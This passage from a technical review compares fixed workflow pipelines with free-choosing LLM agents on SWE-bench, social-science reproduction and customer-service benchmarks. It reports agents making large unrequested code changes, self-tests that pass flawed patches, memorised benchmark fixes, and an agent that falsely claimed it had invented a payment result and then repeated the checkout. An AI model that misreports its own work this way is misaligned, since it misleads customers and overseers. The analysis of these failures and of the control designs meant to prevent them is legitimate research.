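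The gain depends on restoring the files as well as moving back. With the note and the old context but without the old files, the success rate was 43.9%, well below that of the agent that never went back. Without the note, it was 51.2%. A workflow graph that lets an agent return to an earlier step therefore also needs a way to undo or offset what the agent has done since, or going back may do more harm than good. Rewinding can't undo effects outside the agent's files, such as a sent email.

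Restarting from the beginning, which discards good work along with the mistakes, is a poor substitute for rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent solved 83.1% of tasks with rewinding, 78.7% without going back, and 70.8% when it restarted after each failure.

The gain on Terminal-Bench is much smaller than the 26 points on the engineering tasks, which Zhuang and colleagues built from requirements that affect one another. Those tasks also favour rewinding because the agent learns which requirement it missed after each failed submission. An agent answering complaints rarely gets such feedback. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes a system that operates programs through their graphical interface. Removing its ability to backtrack lowered success only from 28.2% to 26.3%, while removing the component that tracks progress and updates the plan lowered it to 23.6%.

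### Features that predict the cost

A fixed order takes away little capability when the order is known beforehand and nothing found along the way changes it. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested two small models on an artificial loan calculation and an artificial contract review. Each task required the model to load, check, compute or classify, and report, in that order. The models succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, whether they chose their own steps or software forced them through the sequence with limited retries. The tasks were easy enough that neither arrangement could have done much better.

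A predeclared workflow can handle cases that need different routes if something visible at the start identifies the right one. *Learning Compositional Meta-Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) finds that static workflows do well when the type of task predicts the operations it needs, but badly when a component is unavailable, because they have no way around it. They were also less affected by reworded requests than a trained router was, whose success rate fell by 24 points. In *FlowSteer* (2026), a system that could revise its graph after intermediate feedback averaged 64.2 across twelve datasets, only slightly above the 63.1 averaged by a single fixed graph.

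A fixed order reduces an agent's capability more when each result determines what to look for next. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 200 questions such as which university the founder of SpaceX attended in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*. The agent must find out who the founder is before it can look up the university. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. All the systems used the same model and search tool.

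| Controller | F1 | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.266 | 1.00 |
| Search once, then answer | 0.163 | 0.61 |
| Search twice, then answer | 0.170 | 0.64 |
| Search, verify, then answer | 0.063 | 0.24 |

Requiring a second search barely helped, and requiring a check made the answers much worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fixed workflows are limited less by having too few steps than by having no way to choose steps based on earlier results. Only some questions need another search.

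This result looks different from the one on Finance-Agent, where the choice of controller mattered little, although both benchmarks involve finding evidence. Liu and colleagues' agents searched a local collection of texts, so much of the difficulty was deciding what to look up next. In Finance-Agent, the agent also has to pick the right filing out of many and interpret it correctly.

A predeclared workflow can recover some of this loss by including a loop. Liu and colleagues' controller repeatedly chooses between searching, calling another tool, verifying, answering and stopping, based on the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. It scored 0.236, or 89% of ReAct's score, but used more than twice as many tokens. A developer could write those five options into a graph before the run and leave only the number and order of the steps to the model.

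## Software repair and research tasks: pipelines against open agents

The routing experiments on household and crafting tasks mostly used one weak model, so they provide little evidence of how the capability lost to confinement changes as models improve. In software repair, by contrast, developers have run fixed pipelines and open agents on the same bugs with successive generations of models since 2023.

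Most of them used SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the patch fixes the issue, while others already pass and check that it hasn't broken anything. Two popular subsets are Lite, with 300 tasks, and Verified, with 500 tasks that engineers checked by hand.

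### Agentless and SWE-agent

Agentless, which appeared in 2024, gives the model no say in what happens next. It runs three stages in order:

- *Locate.* The model sees the project's files as a tree and picks the files, and then the passages, that probably contain the fault.
- *Repair.* The model writes several candidate patches for those passages.
- *Validate and select.* The model also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Software runs them on the original code to find the best one, then uses tests to filter and rank the patches, and submits one.

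Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, liken Agentless's pipeline to repair programs from before LLMs, which went through much the same stages using other techniques. SWE-agent, also from 2024, is an open agent that works by typing commands. If a test fails, it can go back and search another file, which Agentless can't do.

One short, fixed workflow suits most issues because almost any repair involves finding the fault, changing the code and testing the change.

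### The same model in both designs

On the Verified leaderboard, Agentless-1.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of the tasks, and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6%. That is a retained utility of 1.51, but several things besides the order of steps could explain it. Anthropic released a stronger version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024, after SWE-agent's run and before that of Agentless-1.5. Agentless also writes many patches and picks one, while SWE-agent refines a single patch. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, two attempts at 33.6% would contain a correct patch 56% of the time, so a good selector with only two patches to choose from could close the whole gap. (Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so it would take more.)

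In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined the records of three pipelines and two free agents on Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pipeline Agentless changed an average of 22 lines per task, while the free agents SWE-agent and OpenHands changed about 100 and 474. The developers' own fixes for the same tasks averaged 39 lines. Much of the free agents' extra code was in new files that nobody had asked for.

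The pipeline's self-checks were also more reliable. In 17% to 26% of the tasks that SWE-agent patched, the patch passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the benchmark's tests. For Agentless, the figure was 4% to 5%.

Agentless fell short on fixes that touch several places. For issues that an engineer would need one to four hours to resolve, the developers' patches changed an average of 6.4 separate passages in 2.1 files, while Agentless's changed 1.8 passages in 1.1 files. Agentless sometimes repaired one place correctly and missed the others. OpenHands did best on these issues, though it solved only 19% of them.

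The two designs also succeeded on different tasks. Of the 261 issues of moderate difficulty, 168 were solved by at least one of the five systems, but only 27 were solved by all five. Agentless alone solved 14 and OpenHands alone solved 15. One of the pipelines used GPT-4o instead of Claude. An open agent could take every step that Agentless takes, but it often doesn't, so it misses some issues that the pipeline solves.

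An agent's tools can matter as much as whether the model controls the steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing every step, a minimal agent with only a command line solved 52.8% of Verified, while Anthropic's own agent, with tools designed for the model, solved 63.2%. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) credit SWE-agent with the first evidence of this kind. Its developers improved the score substantially by redesigning the interface while keeping the model fixed.

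Good tools seem to help less as models improve. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the minimal agent scored 65%, while the five leaderboard entries that used only this model had a median score of 70.4%.

The pipelines' lead shrank too. Two entries on the Lite leaderboard used only Claude 4 Sonnet. ExpeRepair, which follows a fixed sequence with agents working inside the steps, solved 60.3%, and SWE-agent solved 56.7%. ExpeRepair therefore solved 11 more of the 300 tasks, a retained utility of 1.06. *SGAGENT* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same score, 60.7%, for another fixed sequence with Claude 4. SGAgent adds a stage between locating a fault and repairing it, in which an agent reads the surrounding code and proposes how to fix it.

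### What 99 leaderboard entries can separate

Martinez and Franch classified every entry on the two leaderboards up to July 2025 by who decides the next step. In the designs labelled "stages with free movement" below, a person defines the stages and the permitted transitions, and the model chooses among them. These are the results for Verified:

| Who controls the order | Entries | Median | Best |
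|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no agents | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed sequence, one agent inside a step | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed sequence, several agents inside steps | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Stages with free movement, one agent | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Stages with free movement, several agents | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| No preset stages, one agent | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| No preset stages, several agents | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |
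| Unclassified | 16 | 43.9% | 66.4% |

Only the first row, fixed sequences without agents, clearly differs from the rest. Martinez and Franch found statistically significant differences between it and three of the other groups. On Lite, they found no significant differences between groups. They conclude that no single architecture consistently performs best.

Even the first row's low median is due in large part to the age of its entries, which include the benchmark's first baselines. These fetched some files by keyword and prompted a model for a patch. The best of them used Claude 3 Opus and solved 7% of tasks. Across all designs, the best entry that used GPT-4 alone solved 22.4%, and the best that used Claude 4 Opus alone solved 73.2%. Because that gap between models is 51 points, it is hard to draw much from differences between designs unless they use the same model.

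The other large confounder is how many patches a system generates before choosing one. The top entry, ByteDance's TRAE, combined four models. An earlier version, in which three models wrote patches and a fourth picked one, scored 70.4%. The best entry without preset stages, a single agent using a single model, came within two points of the leader. AgentScope, which follows a fixed sequence of reproducing, fixing and testing, ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times and had a specially trained model choose the best result. It scored 63.4%, and no other entry using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better.

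AgentScope and Agentless-1.5 both fix the order of their stages, but their scores differ by almost 13 points. In AgentScope, each stage is an agent that can run commands and edit files, while Agentless prompts the model for one piece of text at a time. This difference in what a stage can do, along with the better selection, probably explains more than the order does.

The company nFactorial first entered a fixed pipeline, which solved 25.8% of tasks. Its later entries let the agent decide how to proceed, and the best of them solved 49.2%. The company also changed the agents' roles between entries, so this is at most suggestive evidence that the freer control flow helped.

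### Models of 2026, and a benchmark that wore out

The minimal agent has since become the standard way to compare models. SWE-bench runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a loop whose only tool is a command line and whose core is about 100 lines of code. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard for 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks in this loop, at $1.29 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%.

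No one seems to have published results for a fixed pipeline with models of this generation. The results for SGAgent, one of the newest staged systems, are with Claude 3.5 and Claude 4. With Claude Opus 5, a pipeline could beat the minimal agent by at most three points, so the pipelines' old advantage on this benchmark has nearly disappeared.

But a score of 97% is suspiciously high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. Engineers judged that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the issue never mentioned. A model that scores 97% solves 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 judged faulty.

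Memorization likely hides differences between pipelines and open agents. The projects and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. A model that remembers the fix hardly needs to search for the fault, so recall helps it in either design.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

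No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI has archived it, and the SWE-bench team has released new tests, including ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should rely on a leaderboard that doesn't publish audits of its tasks and checks for leaked solutions.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids the memory problem by using private code. It presents ten tasks, such as correcting billing or migrating customers, from codebases that the company licensed from other firms. The best of eight combinations of model and agent software, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that free agents are much further from solving ordinary company work than the 97%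 implies.

### Reproducing social-science analyses

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) provide a cleaner comparison on a related task in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*. They made 130 test cases by damaging copies of the code from five published studies whose original code still reproduced their results. Simple cases had wrong file paths, missing packages or typos. Intermediate cases also had missing variables or small gaps in the code, and complex cases lacked whole functions or blocks of analysis. A repair counted only if the code ran and its output matched the original results.

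In the fixed workflow, software ran the script, sent it to the model with the error log, replaced it with the model's new version, and ran it again, for up to five rounds. The fullest prompt also included the published paper and all supporting scripts. The free agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, could look through the files, edit them and rerun the analysis as they liked for up to 20 minutes. All three arrangements used the same model, Qwen3-Coder.

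| Cases | Fixed loop, fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Intermediate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Complex | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% | 0.66 to 0.78 |

Confinement reduced performance the most on the simplest errors, probably because fixing them requires information that the loop doesn't supply. An agent can correct a file path by listing the folder to find the file. The model in the loop has to guess the path from the error message, and it has five guesses. A missing piece of analysis is harder to write, but the loop supplies the paper, which contains much of what the model needs.

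The loop therefore gives the model less information as well as less choice. A developer could add a step that lists the project's files before each repair, and the workflow would still be predeclared. Some of the gap also comes from the agent software, since Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points with the same model and freedom. The agents probably also had time for more than five attempts within the time limit.

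A stronger model made up for some of the confinement. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fixed loop repaired 73.5% of the complex cases with the fullest prompt, more than OpenCode did with Qwen3-Coder. But Shah and colleagues ran the agents only with Qwen3-Coder, so it is unknown how much Gemini would have gained from the same freedom.

The agents ran in the same container as the correct outputs, which is a weakness of the setup. The researchers checked the logs and found that no agent had read those outputs before finishing its repair.

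### Extracting datasets from papers

An agent's freedom to choose its own steps seems to matter less when all the information is in one document. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) had a small model, openPangu-Embedded-7B, list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 machine learning papers, with at most five records per paper. The fixed workflow parsed each paper, extracted its title and authors, and prompted the model for the names of datasets and then for details of each one. It produced 158 records.

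The "reflective" agent followed the same plan but also scored the result of each step, could retry a step up to twice if the result was poor, and carried notes from earlier papers into later prompts. It produced 165 records with simple scoring rules and 168 when a model's criticism was added. The fixed workflow produced 94% as many records as the best agent.

Nobody checked which records were correct, and each system ran only once. The best agent found 30 records that the workflow missed, but it missed 20 that the workflow found. The agents' records included links to the datasets no more often than the workflow's did.

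The 6% difference is a poor estimate of what a free agent would add, because the comparison measures local retry more than free choice. In one case, the agent noted when criticizing its work that it had read mainly the abstract and introduction and should look in the experiments section, but it had no tool for fetching a particular section. Zhang and colleagues designed a version with twelve tools that the agent could choose among freely, but have not reported results for it.

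### Do stronger models raise the cost of confinement?

A better model helps both the pipeline, which performs each stage better, and the free agent, which also gets better at recovering from mistakes. Suppose that a pipeline solves a share s of the tasks, and that a free agent solves the same ones plus a share b of the pipeline's failures. Then:

retained utility = s / (s + (1 − s)·b)

If a pipeline solves 50% of the tasks and a free agent recovers 20% of the failures, retained utility is 0.83. If a better model raises these figures to 90% and 60%, retained utility rises to 0.94. It rises even though the free agent recovers three times as large a share of the failures, because the pipeline leaves far fewer failures to recover.

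Harder work can go the other way. If the better model takes the pipeline from 10% to 25% and recovery from 5% to 30%, retained utility falls from 0.69 to 0.53. (All these figures are invented, and the formula ignores tasks that a free agent gets wrong by wandering off, which Ceka and colleagues' results show to be common with older models.)

From 2024 to mid-2025, the free agents improved faster. SWE-agent went from 33.6% to 66.6% on Verified, and the pipelines' lead with the same model fell from 17 points to about four on Lite. However, the two gaps come from different subsets, and the change of model version inflates the first. Better models mostly removed the free agents' handicap by making them less likely to go off course in long runs. As a result, confinement went from improving performance to making roughly no difference.

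What happened next is less certain because later comparisons left out pipelines. On issues like those in Verified, a modern model in a good pipeline would probably lose very little, since one pass through locating, repairing and testing should usually be enough. On unfamiliar company code, where the best free agent still fails in three attempts out of five, the ability to return to an earlier step is likely to become more valuable with each new model. The evidence from single-shot plans is no firmer, since the loss tended to shrink with stronger planners, but unevenly.

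The kind of step in a pipeline matters more than the model. A better model can't make a pipeline edit four files if the graph passes only one file to the editing step. The fixed pipelines that kept up with open agents in 2025 had agents inside their stages, with tools to search and edit the project, so they constrained little beyond the order of the work.

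## Customer service and office procedures

Fixed workflows should do best in customer service, where the company has a written policy, a known set of tools and a steady stream of similar requests. However, a refund to the wrong customer stays paid until somebody notices, whereas a programmer can throw away a bad patch before anyone uses it.

### How τ²-bench scores a conversation

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the τ-bench of Yao and colleagues. An LLM plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The benchmark has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks.

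After each conversation, software compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. In airline and retail tasks, the agent must also have told the customer everything essential, such as the flight times, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). In telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone, and a repair counts only if the phone's state shows that the fault is gone. The expected result reflects the policy, so if the policy forbids a refund, the correct final database contains no refund. An agent can reach the right result in any way, so it can skip an identity check and still pass.

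Because a customer usually gets only one conversation, pass^k (success in all k attempts) is more informative here than a single success. One free agent, built on GPT-5.4, succeeded in 38.4% of single attempts at the telecom tasks and solved 19.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved only about 2% of them all four times. The agent must therefore handle some requests reliably and fail others nearly every time. A workflow author has some chance of fixing failures that recur on the same requests.

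### What free agents score

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, which collects figures from model developers. It scored 99.3%, against an average of 78.6% over 30 models. It also led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* list with 91.9%, against an average of 75.2%. Airline scores are lower. The best on AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline* list in August 2026 was 76.5%, by a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Developers choose their own test settings, so small differences between these scores mean little.

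A high score on one set of procedures may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32.1% on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues, and 8.3% on the benchmark's insurance tasks. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 65.8% on the insurance tasks.

### Turning a policy into guidance

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested whether a workflow graph helps an agent follow a policy. GPT-5.4 wrote one graph for each domain by listing the tools that change records, working out the kinds of request a customer might make, and writing a procedure for each kind. Software then checked that a run could reach every node and looked for record-changing tools that no node authorised. The team compared the finished graphs, which had 104 to 158 nodes, with the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs.

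A separate LLM call (the verifier) runs before the agent answers each message. It keeps a position in the graph for every open request. From there it moves past each step that the conversation shows to be complete, stops at the first incomplete one, and tells the agent to do it. The verifier accepts the customer's word for a preference or consent, but requires a tool result to confirm eligibility. In one example, the agent tries to book a flight immediately. The verifier sends it back to ask for the customer's ID, then takes it through the search, payment, baggage and confirmation steps before authorising the booking.

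PolicyGuide's guidance is advisory. If the agent tries to change a record without authorisation, the software removes the call and the verifier explains which step is missing. This happens only once per customer message, so a repeated call goes through. In a stress test that forced ten retries in each of 13 saved conversations, all 130 went through. Because the agent can leave the graph, the results measure the benefit of a declared procedure more than the capability lost to confinement.

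### Refusals prevented and work completed

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with a free agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only the calls that change records. All three used GPT-5.4. Each task requires the agent either to refuse a forbidden change or to complete a permitted one. The table gives the number of tasks each system solved in all four attempts, calculated from the published rates.

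| Domain and task | Tasks | Free agent | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, refuse | 24 | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| Airline, complete | 26 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Retail, refuse | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Retail, complete | 107 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Telecom, refuse | 43 | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| Telecom, complete | 71 | 3 | 2 | 39 |

PolicyGuide solved 58 more tasks than the free agent, and 42 of those were permitted changes. Preventing forbidden actions therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain. PolicyGuard added eight correct refusals but no net increase in completed changes. Checking the final action can stop a mistake, but it does little to help the agent complete the earlier steps.

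Violations fell. In single attempts, the failure rate on tasks that called for a refusal dropped from 13.5% to 2.1% in airline, from 7.1% to 3.6% in retail and from 27.9% to 10.5% in telecom. When simulated customers lied about their eligibility on 20 airline tasks, they obtained a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts with the free agent and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

The gain in retail was too small to be statistically significant. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to how often a rule depends on the outcome of an earlier step. They counted 27 of 50 rules that do in telecom, 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. A retail agent mostly has to check a few conditions, in any order, before it makes a change, whereas a telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, ask for a fix, check the result and then decide what to try next.

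Giving the agent the graph was not enough. With the graph in its instructions but no verifier, its score fell from 57.5% to 35.0% on 40 retail tasks. On 40 telecom tasks, a verifier with only the policy text raised the score from 25.0% to 35.0%, and a verifier with the graph raised it to 67.5%. FlowAgent, an older controller that can reject calls made out of order, scored 35.0% with the same graph. (All these scores require four successes out of four.)

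The telecom gain probably overstates what a company would see with a better model. The free agent scored 38.4% in single attempts, about half the average that LLM Stats lists. PolicyGuide's 86.6% is also well below the best free agent's 99.3%. On the airline tasks, the gain was 16 points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started from a much higher score. With Sonnet, PolicyGuard did as well as PolicyGuide.

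Guidance also added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each conversation and made conversations more than five times as long. In retail, the average length rose from about 35 seconds to 194 seconds.

### Requests that break a fixed path

Some requests are hard for any procedure. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) had an LLM read transcripts of a free agent's retail conversations and identify the tasks with conflicting demands. It picked 61 of the 114 tasks, which the team then sorted by hand. A task counts as solved here if the agent succeeded in at least three of four attempts.

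| Source of difficulty | Tasks | Solved by the free agent |
|---|---|---|
| The customer names a fallback | 17 | 11 |
| Several orders or changes at once | 15 | 8 |
| The agent must find the right record first | 11 | 9 |
| The customer revises the request at confirmation | 10 | 4 |
| Price, payment or product constraints | 8 | 5 |

These results come from an agent that wasn't confined to a fixed workflow graph, so freedom alone doesn't solve the problem. The requirements for a fixed graph would depend on the type of request.

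*Fallbacks* are fairly easy to declare. To handle a customer who wants an exchange, or a refund if the size is out of stock, the graph needs one branch after the stock check. A longer list of preferences needs a loop that tries each in turn and a place to store the list.

*Linked goals* are harder because two procedures that each work alone can block each other. In the retail domain, an agent that cancels an order can no longer change its address or payment method. A soundness check on each procedure would miss this unless both graphs represented the order's status as a shared place. Four changes can happen in 24 sequences, and the graph has to exclude the ones that fail.

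If a customer changes their mind before the agent has changed any record, the workflow graph needs only an edge back to the confirmation step. After that, it needs a compensating step, if one exists. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a customer who asks to transfer $1,000, learns that the account holds only $180, and says they meant $50. The agent validated the new amount and then made the transfer. A graph with a loop back to validation would cover this case.

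*Steps that only the customer can take* are common in telecom, where the agent can't restart the customer's phone or turn off its airplane mode. For each such step, the graph needs an instruction, a wait, a check of the result, and a path for a customer who does the wrong thing or never replies. PolicyGuide helped most on the telecom tasks, even though these steps seem poorly suited to a fixed graph. The support manual already lists the possible states of the phone and the response to each, so the graph can cover what the customer might do without predicting which it will be.

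In most of the conversations that Chen, Liu and Yu's system treated as difficult, the difficulty appeared only after the opening message. For instance, a customer asks for delivery to "my default address", and the agent has to retrieve the account to find out which address that is. A system that chose a fixed path from the first message would often choose before the difficulty appeared.

### Extra deliberation for difficult cases

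Chen, Liu and Yu let the agent work freely on routine requests and add checks only when a request becomes complicated. At each customer message, a short call to the same model classifies the conversation as simple or complex. Once labelled complex, a conversation stays that way until it ends. Before the agent changes a record in a complex conversation, the model checks again whether the change affects the right record, fits what the customer said earlier and leaves later requests possible. It can approve the change, correct it, ask the customer a question or drop it.

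The team tried three pairings of a customer model and an agent model. The figures for the other 53 tasks can be calculated from the published totals.

| Customer / agent | 61 conflicted tasks, before and after | Other 53 tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 37, 45 | 30, 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 / ChatGPT 5.5 | 48, 53 | 48, 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 41, 45 | 48, 48 |

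The number of conflicted tasks solved rose by four to eight in every pairing. But with ChatGPT 5.5, the number of other tasks solved fell by 12, taking the overall rate from 84.2% to 78.1%. Chen, Liu and Yu say that the router escalated only conflicted tasks and that the mixed overall results fit a selective method, but this doesn't explain the loss. If the router left the other tasks alone, the agent handled them the same way both times, and the difference of 12 must come from chance or from some other change between the runs. Either would also cast doubt on the gains of four to eight tasks.

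In the first pairing, the extra checks ran in only 29 conversations, spread over 21 tasks, so the approach adds little overhead. Concentrating checks just before a change to the records is sensible, but the evidence that this raises reliability is still weak.

### Obeying the rules without finishing the job

Thinkingbox suggests that the strongest free agents seldom fail by making wrong changes to records. Li and colleagues gave each failed attempt one main label. For Claude Opus 5, 96.4% of failures involved trouble with tools, such as a failed lookup, and 2.0% were wrong changes. For o3-pro, an older model, wrong changes made up 27.8%. A graph that only forbids bad changes would therefore address few of Opus 5's failures.

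Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of the tasks on all 20 tries. Thinkingbox's simulated customers are cooperative and keep the same goal throughout, so these figures don't measure performance with customers who change their minds.

CRM-Agent-Bench, a customer relationship management benchmark that Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce released in December 2026, tests agents that are already partly confined. At each customer message, the model picks one node of a graph and sees only that node's tools, but it can pick any other node at the next message. Sixteen models attempted 555 tasks, and a task counted as solved only if it passed every check on actions, replies and records. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. Over three rounds, the leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% and solved 78.2% of the tasks every time. The researchers published no results for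 the same models without the graph, so retained utility is unknown.

The benchmark measures whether agents obey prohibitions separately from whether they complete tasks, which matters because an agent that does very little will break few rules. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents respected all of them in 91.2% of attempts but passed every check in only 66.8%. In nearly three quarters of the failed attempts on these tasks, the agent broke no prohibition. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions (95.2%) but ranked 14th of 16 models overall.

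A stricter graph would prevent some of the remaining errors. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took a payment of $15.50 and awarded 155 loyalty points. The customer then asked for details that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly said that it had invented the earlier result, and ran the whole checkout again. The customer ended up with 310 points and a second transaction. In a workflow net without a loop back to checkout, the first payment would have used up the token that the second one needed. The benchmark's graph restricts which tools are available to the model at each message but doesn't record that checkout is finished.

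### What Salesforce changed

Salesforce has added scripted control to Agentforce, its agent platform, which began with much freer agents. In the earlier version, the LLM made every decision during the conversation, with what Salesforce describes as "no guaranteed path through the workflow". The company says that small variations in context could send an agent down a different route, which it considers acceptable for many conversations but not for approving a loan or triaging a patient.

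Salesforce's *Agent Script* describes the company's remedy, a scripting language that combines fixed rules with the model's reasoning. Developers can turn an instruction containing "always", "before" or "never" into code that runs regardless of what the model decides. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* gives the example of a customer's exchange request, in which the script carries out the required actions in order and leaves the rest to the model. Olfa Kharrat, a product director at the company, sets out six levels of control, from a model that chooses actions without instructions to a script that determines the flow.

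A Salesforce spokesperson told the trade site Salesforce Ben that models tend to drop instructions as workflows become more complex, and that in finance or health care "90% consistency is not okay". Salesforce is a vendor explaining its own product, but most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons. In Salesforce's benchmark, the best model solved 78.2% of the tasks in all three rounds, which suggests that choosing among the nodes of a graph is not enough to meet the spokesperson's standard.

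Salesforce does not script everything. It reports that its agent handled questions involving competitors' products well when given a broad instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The agent could then give useful advice on connecting other products without sending business to rivals. Salesforce says it found this balance by watching real conversations. A rule about tone or loyalty has no natural sequence of steps, so a workflow graph would have little to enforce.

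### If the guidance were binding

An audit of PolicyGuide's telecom conversations gives a rough idea of what strict enforcement would do. Two members of the team wrote rules for the correct order of steps, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and applied them to 160 attempts at 40 tasks.

| System | Right result | Right result and every step in order |
|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 79 | 28 |
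| Free agent with the graph in its instructions | 78 | 63 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuide reached the right result in 142 attempts (89%), but in 52 of them it skipped or misplaced a step. Software that enforced these rules would have stopped those 52 attempts at the faulty step. If all 52 had then failed, 90 attempts (56%) would have succeeded. If the agent had always done the missing step and carried on, the total would have stayed at 142. The free agent succeeded 79 times, so retained utility would be between 1.14 and 1.80, provided that enforcement did not disrupt other attempts. If the company counts only conversations that followed the procedure, the free agent's total falls to 28 and the ratio is at least 3.2.

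Structure also caused some failures. In 10 of PolicyGuide's 18 failed attempts, the verifier sent the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair. When the free agent is weak, such losses are small compared with the gains. But when the free agent already gets the right result 99% of the time, structure can improve outcomes by almost nothing, and a few premature handovers would make the confined system worse. Structure can still provide proof that the agent checked the customer's identity and asked for consent, which τ²-bench doesn't score.

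For customer service, the evidence favours structure where the procedure is long, its steps depend on one another and the model tends to lose track of which step it is on. The gain is much smaller for retail requests, where Kang and colleagues found that full guidance added two reliable successes out of 114 and a check on record changes alone added one.

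## Designs that fix only part of the workflow

A developer can fix part of a run and leave the rest to the model. The software can fix only the outer stages, limit the model to a set of graphs, forbid a few orderings of steps, or restrict how untrusted data influences the run. It can also pass difficult cases to someone else. Each design guarantees less than a fully fixed workflow but can complete more kinds of work.

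### A free agent inside a fixed step

In one such design, the outer graph is fixed, but some of its steps contain an agent that is free to choose its own actions. Chen and colleagues describe the graph as routing the task, merging the agents' results and guarding irreversible actions. A step can also contain a smaller workflow or a checkpoint that requires a person's approval.

In the complaints office, an agent might carry out the step "process complaint" as it likes, with up to five calls to three tools that read the customer's record, the order and the delivery log. It could make those calls in 363 sequences. Nobody has checked these sequences, but none can do much harm because the tools only read data. The net still ensures that an evaluation follows and that archiving comes last.

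Suppose the developer adds tools for refunds, email and archiving to the same step. The number of sequences rises to 9,330, and in some of them the agent archives the file before anyone has evaluated the complaint, even though the net is still sound and its "archive" transition still fires last. A proof about transitions applies to real actions only if each action it mentions is available in its own step and nowhere else. Including a command line in a step usually breaks this condition, because it can do most of what the other tools do.

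The step also has to end. A soundness check doesn't cover what happens inside it, so it can't detect an agent that keeps searching forever. The developer needs a limit on calls, a time limit, and a path for the workflow to follow when the step reaches either limit. A nested workflow is easier to handle. If it is sound, it takes one token, returns one and leaves none behind, so it can be treated as a single transition in the outer net.

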